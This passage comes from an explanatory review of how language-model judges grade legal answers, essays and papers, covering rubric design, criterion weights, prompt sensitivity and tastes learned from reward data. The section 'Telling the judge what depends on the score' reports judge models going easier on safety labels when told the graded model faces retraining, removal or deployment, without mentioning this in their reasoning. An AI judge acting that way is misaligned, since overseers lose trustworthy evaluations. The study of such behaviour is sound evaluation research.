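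GPT-4o gave no sign of noticing other errors. The examiners found that Claude Sonnet 4 had cited articles of law that do not exist, but GPT-4o described the cited provisions as "correctly referenced". The prompt did not include the statute, so GPT-4o may have lacked the information to catch this error. GPT-4.1's judgment assigned the case to a panel of several members when it needed only one. This error should have been easier to catch because the answer key covered the size of the panel, but GPT-4o's comments on the judgment's construction were about section headings.

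Karp and colleagues think GPT-4o focused too much on surface features, but that probably doesn't fully explain Bielik's marks. The examiners found Bielik's text too terse to understand, so good prose is unlikely to be why GPT-4o gave it 85 points. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to any text that broadly resembled a judgment. It might also have given a correct judgment 99, but the exercise didn't include one for comparison.

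The examiners knew that models had written the judgments, because the researchers could not legally hide this, and knowing it may have made them harsher. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since doubling their marks would still leave Bielik at 16. The examiners also admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first and that they found the faults on closer reading. The study covers three answers and uses a judge model from 2024, so it is best read as examples of what can go wrong.

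### What should a missing legal provision cost?

Newer models came much closer to human examiners on the Thai bar exam. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers. All of them had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation, which bases the mark on both the conclusion and the reasoning. For a correct conclusion the regulation allows these marks:

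| Reasoning | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the Royal Gazette had not yet published it. In part (a), two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. In part (b), two of the new directors bought 20 refrigerators from another seller, and the company refused to accept them. The task was to decide whether each seller could claim against the company.

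Both could. Under Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a company can normally rely on a registered change of directors and refuse to honour what the old ones signed. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for outsiders who acted in good faith, and the official answer decides part (a) on that basis. The exception does not affect part (b), where the new directors already had authority.

One candidate reached both correct conclusions. On part (a), the candidate wrote that outsiders could not be expected to know of a change that the Gazette had not published, and that the law therefore protected the seller. This is close to the good-faith exception, but the candidate never named Section 1023/1. The three examiners scored the answer 1, 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each scored it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it 6.

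All three models pointed out the missing section, but they disagreed with the examiners about how much credit the answer should lose for it, and the examiners disagreed with each other. The strictest examiner thought that reasoning without the decisive provision deserved minimal credit, while the second wrote that the provision was implicit. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both views compatible with the regulation, which does not specify a deduction for leaving out a provision.

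However, under the regulation examiners should mark each issue separately, and the official answer allots five points to each part. If the reasoning in part (b) is good, that part earns 3.5 to 4 points. The total is then 3.5 to 4.5 if the reasoning in part (a) is unusable, which earns at most half a point, and 7 to 8 if it is good. A total of 1 leaves at most one point for part (b), the bottom of the range for "somewhat acceptable" reasoning, yet the strict examiner's comment contains no criticism of that part. The examiner may have had an unstated objection, but on this evidence the 1 is too low, and the models' marks are as defensible as the 7 and the 8.

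GPT-5.4 Mini's marks are harder to defend. It gave 7.5 or 8 to this answer and two others with the same omission. Its comments consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, yet it put the answers in the range for good reasoning because their conclusions were correct. GPT-5.4 Mini is a 2026 model, but this is the same failure as GPT-4o's "minor discrepancy".

A study that compares only marks can count an evaluator as agreeing with examiners even when the evaluator missed an error. Two examiners decided that another answer, about a partnership, had a wrong conclusion but good reasoning, which allows 2 to 4 points. They gave it 4 and 3. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave it 4 as well, but they judged the conclusion correct and the reasoning only somewhat acceptable, even though they had the official answer to check against.

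These three leading models still agreed more with each other when they had the official answer. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle more than two graders, was .77 with the official answer and .47 without it. The examiners' alpha was lower, at .36, mainly because of the three answers that omitted Section 1023/1. Without those three answers, alpha was .73 for the examiners and .79 for the models. But a shared reference can also lead several graders to the same misreading.

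### Credit for the form of reasoning

*The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) argues that judges mistake a numbered list of checks for careful reasoning even when nobody carried out the checks. Shehata and Li collected 22,500 samples of reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on general questions, programming tasks and conversations. The prompts contained false leads and told each model that other models had reached a consensus. A judge from a different company then rated how well each sample used evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

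The researchers compared this rating, E, with the verdict on the final answer, A, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

$$D = \frac{E-1}{4} - A.$$

A judge counted as "captured" when D was above 0.5, which can happen only if the answer is wrong and the evidence rating is 4 or 5. About 8.7% of all samples met this condition. The rate among wrong answers must be higher, because the total also includes correct answers.

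Giving a wrong answer a high rating for evidence isn't always a mistake. The Thai regulation allows up to 4 points for good reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, and a programmer can investigate a fault sensibly and still misdiagnose it. It also matters who decided that the answer was wrong. Shehata and Li describe A in one place as the judge's own verdict, which would mean the judge had noticed the error and was rating the reasoning separately. Elsewhere they describe it as an objective check, in which case the judge may have missed the error.

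The evidence that form caused the high ratings is weak. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the rhetorical devices in each sample, and a statistical model used those labels to predict which judges had been captured. But Gemini's input included the judges' ratings and the verdicts on the answers. One of its labels was also "evaluator capture", and using that label to predict capture is circular.

One check that did not depend on Gemini alone was a count of formatting marks, such as list items and brackets. Samples that Gemini labelled as performative contained an average of 10.6 marks, compared with 7.9 in the others. This suggests that the labels partly reflect real formatting, though the correlation was only .16. The difference doesn't show that formatting raised the ratings. Testing that would require a judge to rate the same wrong reasoning with and without its numbered steps.

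### Weaknesses in research papers

Reviewers of research papers have to find flaws that the authors missed or played down. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by 12 models with human reviews of 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Most of the models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest, 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human ratings on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

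These gaps measure how harshly a reviewer grades, not how well the reviewer finds flaws. A reviewer who takes half a point off every paper will look rigorous without having found any. A generous reviewer may list every flaw and take no points off for them.

Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did (15 percentage points smaller for GPT-5.4), and several devoted a larger share to reproducibility. A model that is easily satisfied by fluent writing would also complain about clarity less often, so this result doesn't rule out that models care mostly about presentation. Requests for more experimental detail fit almost any paper, so they may not reflect close reading.

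Comparing shares of criticisms can also mislead because most of the models wrote reviews two to three times as long as the human ones. If a person makes two criticisms of clarity out of six and a model makes the same two out of 12, clarity accounts for 33% of the person's criticisms but only 17% of the model's.

A model reviewing a paper may take some of its criticisms from the paper itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. A reviewer that does this can write a plausible list of weaknesses without detecting any itself. It might also penalise authors for being honest about their work's limitations.

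### Planting errors

Researchers can measure error detection directly by planting errors, because they then know where each one is. Evaluators can detect errors well in short answers. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o more than halved its scores for answers with a factual error. An error in a long text, however, has far more correct material around it.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered nearly 150 full papers so that their logic no longer held together, then had AI reviewers assess them. The reviewers failed to detect the faults. Everything needed to find the faults was in the papers, so ignorance of outside facts poorly explains the failure. The result suggests that the reviewers did not check the reasoning, though it may not apply to systems newer than 2025.

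*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (November 2026), an experiment with newer models, distinguishes avoiding an error from pointing it out. Eight models wrote court rulings after reading lawyers' arguments that contained a planted error, with the correct record also available. They adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three of the models wrote 81 of those.

But on average, the models explicitly corrected the lawyer in only 9% of rulings. Claude Opus 5 did so in 53%, far more often than any other model. When the prompt said the judge had to address such errors, the average rose to 25% and Claude Opus 5's rate to 84%.

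The change of prompt suggests that models can often name an error but don't unless asked. However, these models were writing rulings, which can be correct without mentioning the lawyer's mistake, and a grader has to point out a student's mistakes. Some models may also have remembered the case instead of checking the record.

Judges can also check facts quite well when that is the whole task. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model judged 500 facts and was right about 92% of those from short answers and 94% of those from long ones. Even so, a judge that wrongly rejected 6% of true claims would object, on average, to 2.4 claims in an essay with 40 claims and no errors.

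Language-model judges are much less accurate on ambiguous cases. On the accuracy task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), they were right about 96% of the time overall but only about 64% of the time on ambiguous items. Reducing the models' reasoning effort barely changed either figure. Essays contain many ambiguous claims, such as that rent control "often" reduces the supply of housing, where a single adverb may be the error.

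### Not knowing, not checking and not deducting

Planted errors can also show where a judge fails. Let k be the share of the errors that concern facts the judge knows, c the share of those that it notices while grading, and d the average deduction when it notices one. If it deducts nothing for errors it doesn't notice, and notices only those it has the knowledge to recognise, its average deduction per error is

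$$k \times c \times d.$$

Suppose a judge knows 90% of the relevant facts, notices half of the errors it could recognise, and deducts one mark for each error it notices, where human examiners would deduct three. Its average deduction per error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.45 marks. Knowing all the relevant facts would raise this only to 0.5. Noticing every error it could recognise would raise it to 0.9, and deducting three marks for each error it notices would raise it to 1.35.

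To estimate k, researchers can show the judge each false claim on its own and ask whether it is true. Measuring c is harder, because asking a judge to list the errors in an essay also prompts it to look for them, as the court experiment suggests. The comments it writes during ordinary grading are a better guide, although a judge may detect an error without mentioning it. To estimate d, researchers can compare the grades of essays with and without the error when the comments name it. They should also include error-free essays, so that a judge that reports errors everywhere doesn't score well.

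A reference answer or a search tool mainly helps when the evaluator lacks knowledge. With access to the Polish statute, GPT-4o could have found that some of the cited articles do not exist. But it already had the correct paragraph of Article 107 and still took off only two points.

A judge may also grade by what it learned in training instead of by the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and writing candidate answers to match each version. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer agrees with the reference, but the study reports failures when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Overruling a false reference is sensible if the aim is to find the truth, but a judge with outdated training could also overrule a correct reference, for example in a law exam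 soon after the law has changed, which would be a serious fault.

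## How do rubrics and grading instructions change these biases?

A judge can favour polished essays because the rubric awards marks for polish, or because the judge departs from a rubric that doesn't. Llama 3.3 70B departed from its instructions when Jadhav and colleagues told it to ignore style, still taking an average of 1.90 points out of 10 off informal essays.

Rewriting a rubric removes only the bias that the rubric causes. To measure this, examiners can have trained markers apply the rubric strictly to versions of an essay that differ only in the feature being tested. If the language model's scores differ more between versions than the markers' scores do, the excess is the model's own bias.

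The evidence that firmer instructions reduce these biases is poor. Jadhav and colleagues included an instruction to ignore style in every prompt, and the style penalty remained. Because they tested no prompt without the instruction, their study can't show whether it made the penalty smaller. Li and colleagues compared two prompts in their peer-review experiment, and the strict one lowered ratings without consistently changing the reviewers' sensitivity to rhetoric.

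### Rubrics that award marks for surface features

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) used human markers, so no model's preference could affect the result. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean, using a rubric with 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44.

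| Criterion | AI essays' average lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Spelling and related norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria, combined | +8.53 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

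Spelling and register together accounted for 44.7% of the AI essays' lead. All 72 ratings of the AI essays gave the maximum mark for spelling, and 70 did so for register. A model judge that reproduced these marks exactly would agree perfectly with the human markers and give the AI essays the same advantage.

But the AI essays would still have led by about 10 points without the spelling and register criteria, so surface features explain only part of their lead. The rubric gives half its points to expression, which looks generous compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers drew on. If expression were reduced to the official share, and content and organisation scaled up to fill the gap, the AI essays would still lead by about 19 points, because they were ahead by a similar proportion on those parts.

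The sample included only two student essays from each of three school levels, too few to say much about students in general. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the author of each essay as they scored it. They agreed well on total scores but poorly on creativity and natural phrasing, so the students' advantage on those criteria is uncertain.

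Points for spelling are fair in a Korean writing class, though they would not be in an economics exam.

A rubric can also award marks for something that tends to accompany good work. *How Evaluation Proxies Can Displace Professional Judgment*, a blog post, examines a rubric for an assignment in which students must show that they understand a court case. The rubric checks this largely through quotations and references. An answer without a reference scores zero, and a reference without a page or paragraph number doesn't count. The post argues that graders in a hurry will take many references as a sign of understanding. Its author suspects automated graders will too, but the post includes no experiment.

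Either the rubric or the grader can be at fault. If a student explains the judge's reasoning correctly but forgets the page number, the rubric requires a zero, and a more careful grader would only enforce that more reliably. If a student quotes the right passage but misreads it, a grader that gives full marks is at fault, because the rubric says the student must explain each quotation correctly. The post suggests a good check for the second case, which is to ask whether the answer would still make sense without the quotations.

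### Criteria without weights

Many rubrics list criteria without weighting them. If one essay on rent control has better evidence and another has clearer prose, a rubric that lists both criteria does not determine which essay is better, so a judge can pick the clearer one and still follow the rubric.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single way and stays within 12 words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria. If the criteria that the longer answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15, it wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights gives the shorter answer the same margin. In general, let x_k be +1 if the first answer is better on criterion k, −1 if the second is better and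 0 if they are equal. The weighted difference is

$$\sum_k w_k x_k,$$

and the rubric supports a winner only if this has the same sign for every set of weights that the rubric allows.

The researchers told six open-weight judges which answer was better on each criterion. The prompt required a verdict of "undetermined" in conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. All six judges were always right when one answer was at least as good on every criterion, but they still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and that answer was always better on more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden majority voting.

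If a judge picks the essay that wins on most of the criteria, a rubric that has separate criteria for spelling, grammar, layout and referencing but only one for argument would lead it to pick a tidy essay over a well-argued one.

Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so reasoning largely solves the problem of models not following the rule. But it cannot supply weights that the rubric leaves out. In 29.8% of 400 cases where GPT-6.1 Sol read the answers themselves under a rubric with no guidance on trade-offs, it chose a winner without stating how it had resolved the trade-off.

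*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) estimated how much weight judges give to different attributes of an answer on their own. The study used 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each of 21 model judges chose the better answer in every pair and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

The judges often agreed on how two answers differed but disagreed on which was better. Two judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attributes on average, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Both figures exclude two judges with severe position bias. In one pair about home workouts, all 19 judges rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. The 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better overall.

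Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice with a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ chooses A}) \approx \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,d_{jk}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here d_jk records which answer judge j thinks has more of attribute k, w_jk is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b_j is the judge's general tendency to choose the first answer. Suppose two judges agree that answer A is more insightful (d = +1) and answer B is more specific (d = −1), and b_j = 0 for both. If the first judge's weights are 1 for insight and 0.5 for specificity, it chooses A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If the second judge's weights are the reverse, it chooses A only 38% of the time.

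Naming "insight" and "specificity" in a rubric directs both judges to attributes they already agree about. They disagree because they weight attributes differently, and naming the attributes doesn't change those weights. The fitted weights were stable across two halves of the data but differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

To change the weights directly, the researchers kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to reference labels, which recorded the better answer according to people, other models or a benchmark. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges, the researchers also put the six most important attributes into a rubric and compared the result with fitting weights to the same six:

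| Judge | No rubric | Rubric naming six attributes | Fitted weights for the same six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The rubric helped every judge, but fitted weights helped three of them more. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted weights, because the fitting procedure used thousands of labels to learn how much each attribute should count, and the rubric didn't include this information. A rubric with explicit weights might close some of the gap.

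Fitting new weights also cannot correct a judge that is wrong about which answer is accurate. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The labels used to fit the weights can be biased too. If the people or models who supply them prefer long answers, the weights will favour long answers, and in one of the datasets the preferred answers tended to be wordier. These were also chatbot answers rather than essays, and essay markers may disagree about different things.

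### Short criteria or full descriptions

A rubric can name a trait or describe what each score for it looks like. Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt that gave only the scale and any trait names with one that included the full descriptions. Five open-weight models, three from the Llama 3.1 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, scored nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has persuasive essays by American students with a single overall score. DREsS, like ELLIPSE, has essays by learners of English, but with three trait scores instead of six. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed best with the human scores:

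| Collection | Weighted kappa, short prompt | Weighted kappa, full descriptions | Model minus human, short prompt | Model minus human, full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (holistic) | .53 | .60 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE (analytic) | .32 | .24 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| DREsS (analytic) | .41 | .39 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

Full descriptions improved agreement on overall scores for all five models. On trait scores, they lowered agreement for all five models on DREsS but for only two on ELLIPSE, so the advantage of short prompts is less general than the table suggests. Kucia and colleagues think long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. If so, sending each description in its own call should help, but they did not test that.

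The models were harsher on some traits than on others. On ELLIPSE, which has a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about a full point too low. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread:

| Trait | Model minus human, short prompt | Model minus human, full descriptions | Spread of human scores | Spread of model scores, full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
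| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

A judge that takes one point off everyone's grammar score leaves the students in the same order, so strictness about grammar is not in itself a bias against students who make grammatical mistakes. A trait's effect on the order of the totals depends on how widely its scores vary. With full descriptions, the model's grammar scores varied only about half as much as the human ones. In a simple sum of the six traits, grammar would therefore probably separate students less than it does in the human totals, even though the model is much stricter about it.

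The model may have graded strictly because neither the rubric nor the prompt, which called it an expert essay grader, said that the writers were learning English. Human raters often adjust their expectations to the student, but a model without that information may compare every writer with a fluent native speaker.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several judges identical criteria for a sample of ELLIPSE essays. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human score exactly only 14%, 15% and 30% of the time, respectively. Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, matched it 47% of the time, not far below the 51% for individual human raters. Judges given the same criteria can evidently apply very different standards. Most of the judges scored lower than the raters, and Rao and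 Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

When a question has a correct answer, the wording of the criteria may hardly matter. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded model-written answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese exams. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, was .88 with the full rubric and .89 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to .63 and the average score rose by 7% of full marks.

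An essay on rent control has no official answer, so judges have to rely more on the rubric. On six other questions in Lin's study, mostly free writing with no published rubric, the judges gave all the answers much the same mark. Lin also found no sign that judges using full rubrics preferred longer answers or answers from their own model family. No human marked the answers, so the study measures whether the judges agree with one another, not whether their marks are right.

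Having a model write a longer rubric seems to help little. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites work in which model-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement. It also describes a study in which comparing answers in pairs recovered their order of quality almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely recovered it. GPT-5.4 also matched attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs. On American law exams, however, a pairwise judge that had the rubric did no better than direct scoring.

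### One complete rubric or separate criteria

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods. The simplest put the complete human rubric into one prompt and asked for one score. A second had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading. A third split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria and combined their scores with fitted weights. A fourth used software to search for a better prompt, and a fifth checked a list of required items one at a time.

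The researchers tried the first four on 235 persuasive essays by American students, which experts had scored from 1 to 6. The table shows the average size of the error as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.12 is roughly two-thirds of a point.

| Model | Complete rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split into criteria | Automatic prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
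| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

The complete rubric beat the split one for every model, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1. The report's headline figure, that a single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these models with older or smaller ones that also used a single rubric. It therefore measures the improvement in the models rather than the advantage of the format.

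Checking rubric items one at a time suits questions with a definite list of required points. On a set of biology answers, this reduced the average error of all three smaller models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the complete rubric.

RAND's result can be reconciled with Sunkavalli's finding that scoring each trait in a separate call halves halo, because the two measured different things. RAND measured how close one overall grade came to the experts' overall grade. Halo concerns whether a teacher can learn anything from the trait scores beyond the overall impression. A judge with severe halo could still give an excellent overall grade, because that grade requires only an overall impression.

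Splitting a rubric also creates a new source of error, because someone has to choose the weights for combining the scores. If experts give argument a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, an essay with 5 for argument and 2 for style should get 4.1. A system that weights them equally gives it 3.5, an error of 0.6, even though both trait scores are correct. That error is close to the average error of RAND's best method.

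RAND's weights came from only 85 examples per benchmark, which a model had written to match a target score. Real students' essays may differ from these. The automatic prompt search also learned from synthetic examples, and it had the largest errors for four of the five models. The test is therefore stronger evidence against tuning a grader on synthetic essays than against using separate criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that a more structured method agreed better with human scores in most settings, and that rewording or reordering the rubric changed its scores less. The method fixes one reading of each criterion, requires evidence from the text and aligns the scores with human ones.

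A teacher who needs only an overall grade and has a good holistic rubric should probably have the model apply the whole rubric at once. Grading each trait separately is worth the extra model calls when students will see the trait scores or when the rubric already fixes the points for each trait. It also lets examiners see how many of an essay's marks came from style, which a single score doesn't show.

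### No best prompt for every university

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, June 2026) compared the 27 prompts in the British psychology project. The researchers tested each prompt with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as markers, which gave 81 settings. They used 153 of the project's 764 essays, about 50 from each university, and kept the rest for a later test.

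The measure of accuracy was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark. The baseline was the error from giving every essay the average mark for its university.

| University | Best of the 81 settings | Average mark for every essay | Worst of the 81 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| B | 9.7 | 11.4 | 13.9 |
| C | 6.4 | 7.0 | 10.2 |

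The worst settings were much less accurate than assigning grades without reading the essays. A fuller rubric did not guarantee accurate grading, since the best setting at University C had no rubric and the worst at University B had the full one.

The range of errors exaggerates the effect of changing the prompt. At each university, the best and worst settings used different models, so part of the gap is due to the model. The researchers also used the same essays to choose the best setting and to measure its error, which makes that setting look better than it would on new essays.

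The models responded to different parts of the prompt. For Gemini, the amount of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the instructions on how to arrive at a mark explained 35%. Those instructions explained 32% for Claude, and information about the usual distribution of marks explained another 24%. These percentages are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model (the range for Gemini is 29% to 78%), but they don't support using the same prompt design for all models.

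A lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better judge of essays. If b is the average difference between the model's marks and the human marks, and v is the variance of the individual differences around that average, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + v.$$

A judge that marks 8 points too low on average, with v equal to 36, has an error of 10. Telling it the usual distribution of marks could bring b to zero and the error down to 6 without changing how it ranks any pair of essays. If it gave extra marks for jargon before, it would give the same extra marks afterwards. The study did not run its 27 prompts on matched versions of the essays, so it does not show whether any of them reduces such a preference.

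### Telling the judge what depends on the score

Grading instructions sometimes mention what the grade is for. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on three open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). The models first labelled 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers then repeated the test with a note in the prompt about what would happen to the model that wrote the responses. In one version, it would be retrained if it scored low, and in another, it would be permanently removed. In a third, it would be deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

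The judges tended to become more lenient. In the largest shift that the researchers highlight, DeepSeek-R1's rate of "unsafe" labels for subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. They report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and WildGuard. However, averaging their detailed results gives a fall of about 2.7 points on HarmBench but less than half a point on WildGuard, where 13 of the 36 shifts were towards strictness.

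The judges graded more leniently both when the model faced retraining and when a high score would lead to its deployment. Sympathy for a model facing retraining doesn't seem to explain the second result, since the prospect of deployment ought to make a careful judge stricter. The ordinary prompt contained no extra text, so any note marked as important might have had a similar effect. A neutral note of the same length would have tested this.

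The judge's reasoning gave no warning. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with student essays. The nearest comparison used flawed answers to general questions, and the share that DeepSeek-V3 labelled unsafe fell from 73.8% to 61.3% under the deployment note. That comparison is limited because the judges gave safety labels rather than grades, and they are old models. A school could easily test its own judge by grading the same essays with and without a sentence saying that students below the pass mark will have to repeat the year. Unless the consequences of a grade are relevant to the quality of the essay, there is little reason to mention them in the prompt.

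## Why do these biases arise, and what reduces them?

A better rubric can't remove a bias that comes from the model itself. Good writing and good thinking often occur together in the text that models learn from, so a model may treat polish as a sign of quality. The bias may also come from training on people's choices between answers, since those choices partly reflect taste. A third possibility is that a judge relies on style because checking an argument is harder than reading prose. Experiments support the second explanation, but the other two are still mostly conjecture.

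### Style as a clue to quality

The two conjectures are compatible. Suppose a judge makes two estimates of an essay's quality, one by checking the argument and one from the style. Each equals the true quality plus an independent random error, with variance v for the argument and u for the style. The most accurate weighted average then gives the style estimate v/u times as much weight as the argument estimate. If v is 1 and u is 4, style gets a quarter as much weight as the argument. If the argument is so long or technical that v rises to 8 while u stays at 4, style gets twice as much weight as the argument.

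A judge that worked this way would do well on ordinary essays, where style is evidence of the author's thinking. It would make mistakes on matched versions and on essays that a chatbot had polished, because their style no longer depends on the author's thinking. It would also rely on style more in long essays than in short answers.

Some results fit this account. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own answers more when the answers were longer on two benchmarks, as expected if longer answers are harder to evaluate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), empty padding affected the very small Qwen3 1.7B about four times as much as the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. But long answers and small models differ from others in many ways, so neither result isolates the cause. A direct test would be to make the same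 essay easier to check, for instance by giving the judge the correct facts, and measure whether style then shifted the score less.

There is also some evidence about when in training these biases form. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied errors of reasoning and decision-making by swapping models' fine-tuning data. A bias that comes from that data should move with it, while one that comes from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, should stay with the model. The paper traced the biases to pretraining, but it did not study grading. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed a judge through training and found that the later stages made its writing more predictable but barely changed its preference for predictable writing. Other preferences may form later. For example, the preference for conclusions that match a judge's prior beliefs grew when Tulu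 3 was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Tastes learned from people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one was heavy with jargon.

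The researchers then used Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice to make matched versions of chatbot answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. On jargon and vagueness, four reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the presence of more of a feature correlated at +.36 with the reward models' choices and −.12 with people's. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more, because it means people slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded.

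This is one of the few matched tests of jargon itself, though the plain and technical versions don't match perfectly in content. In the paper's example, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical version adds a mechanism, "adipocyte lipolysis" (the breakdown of fat). Still, the human raters saw the same extra content and did not reward it as the models did.

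A reward model can turn a slight preference into a constant one even if it estimates the strength of that preference correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% chance of choosing the answer with jargon corresponds to an advantage of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 units of quality. Most differences in content would outweigh that advantage. But when two versions of an answer differ only in jargon, a model that always adds 0.18 for jargon will score the version with jargon higher every time.

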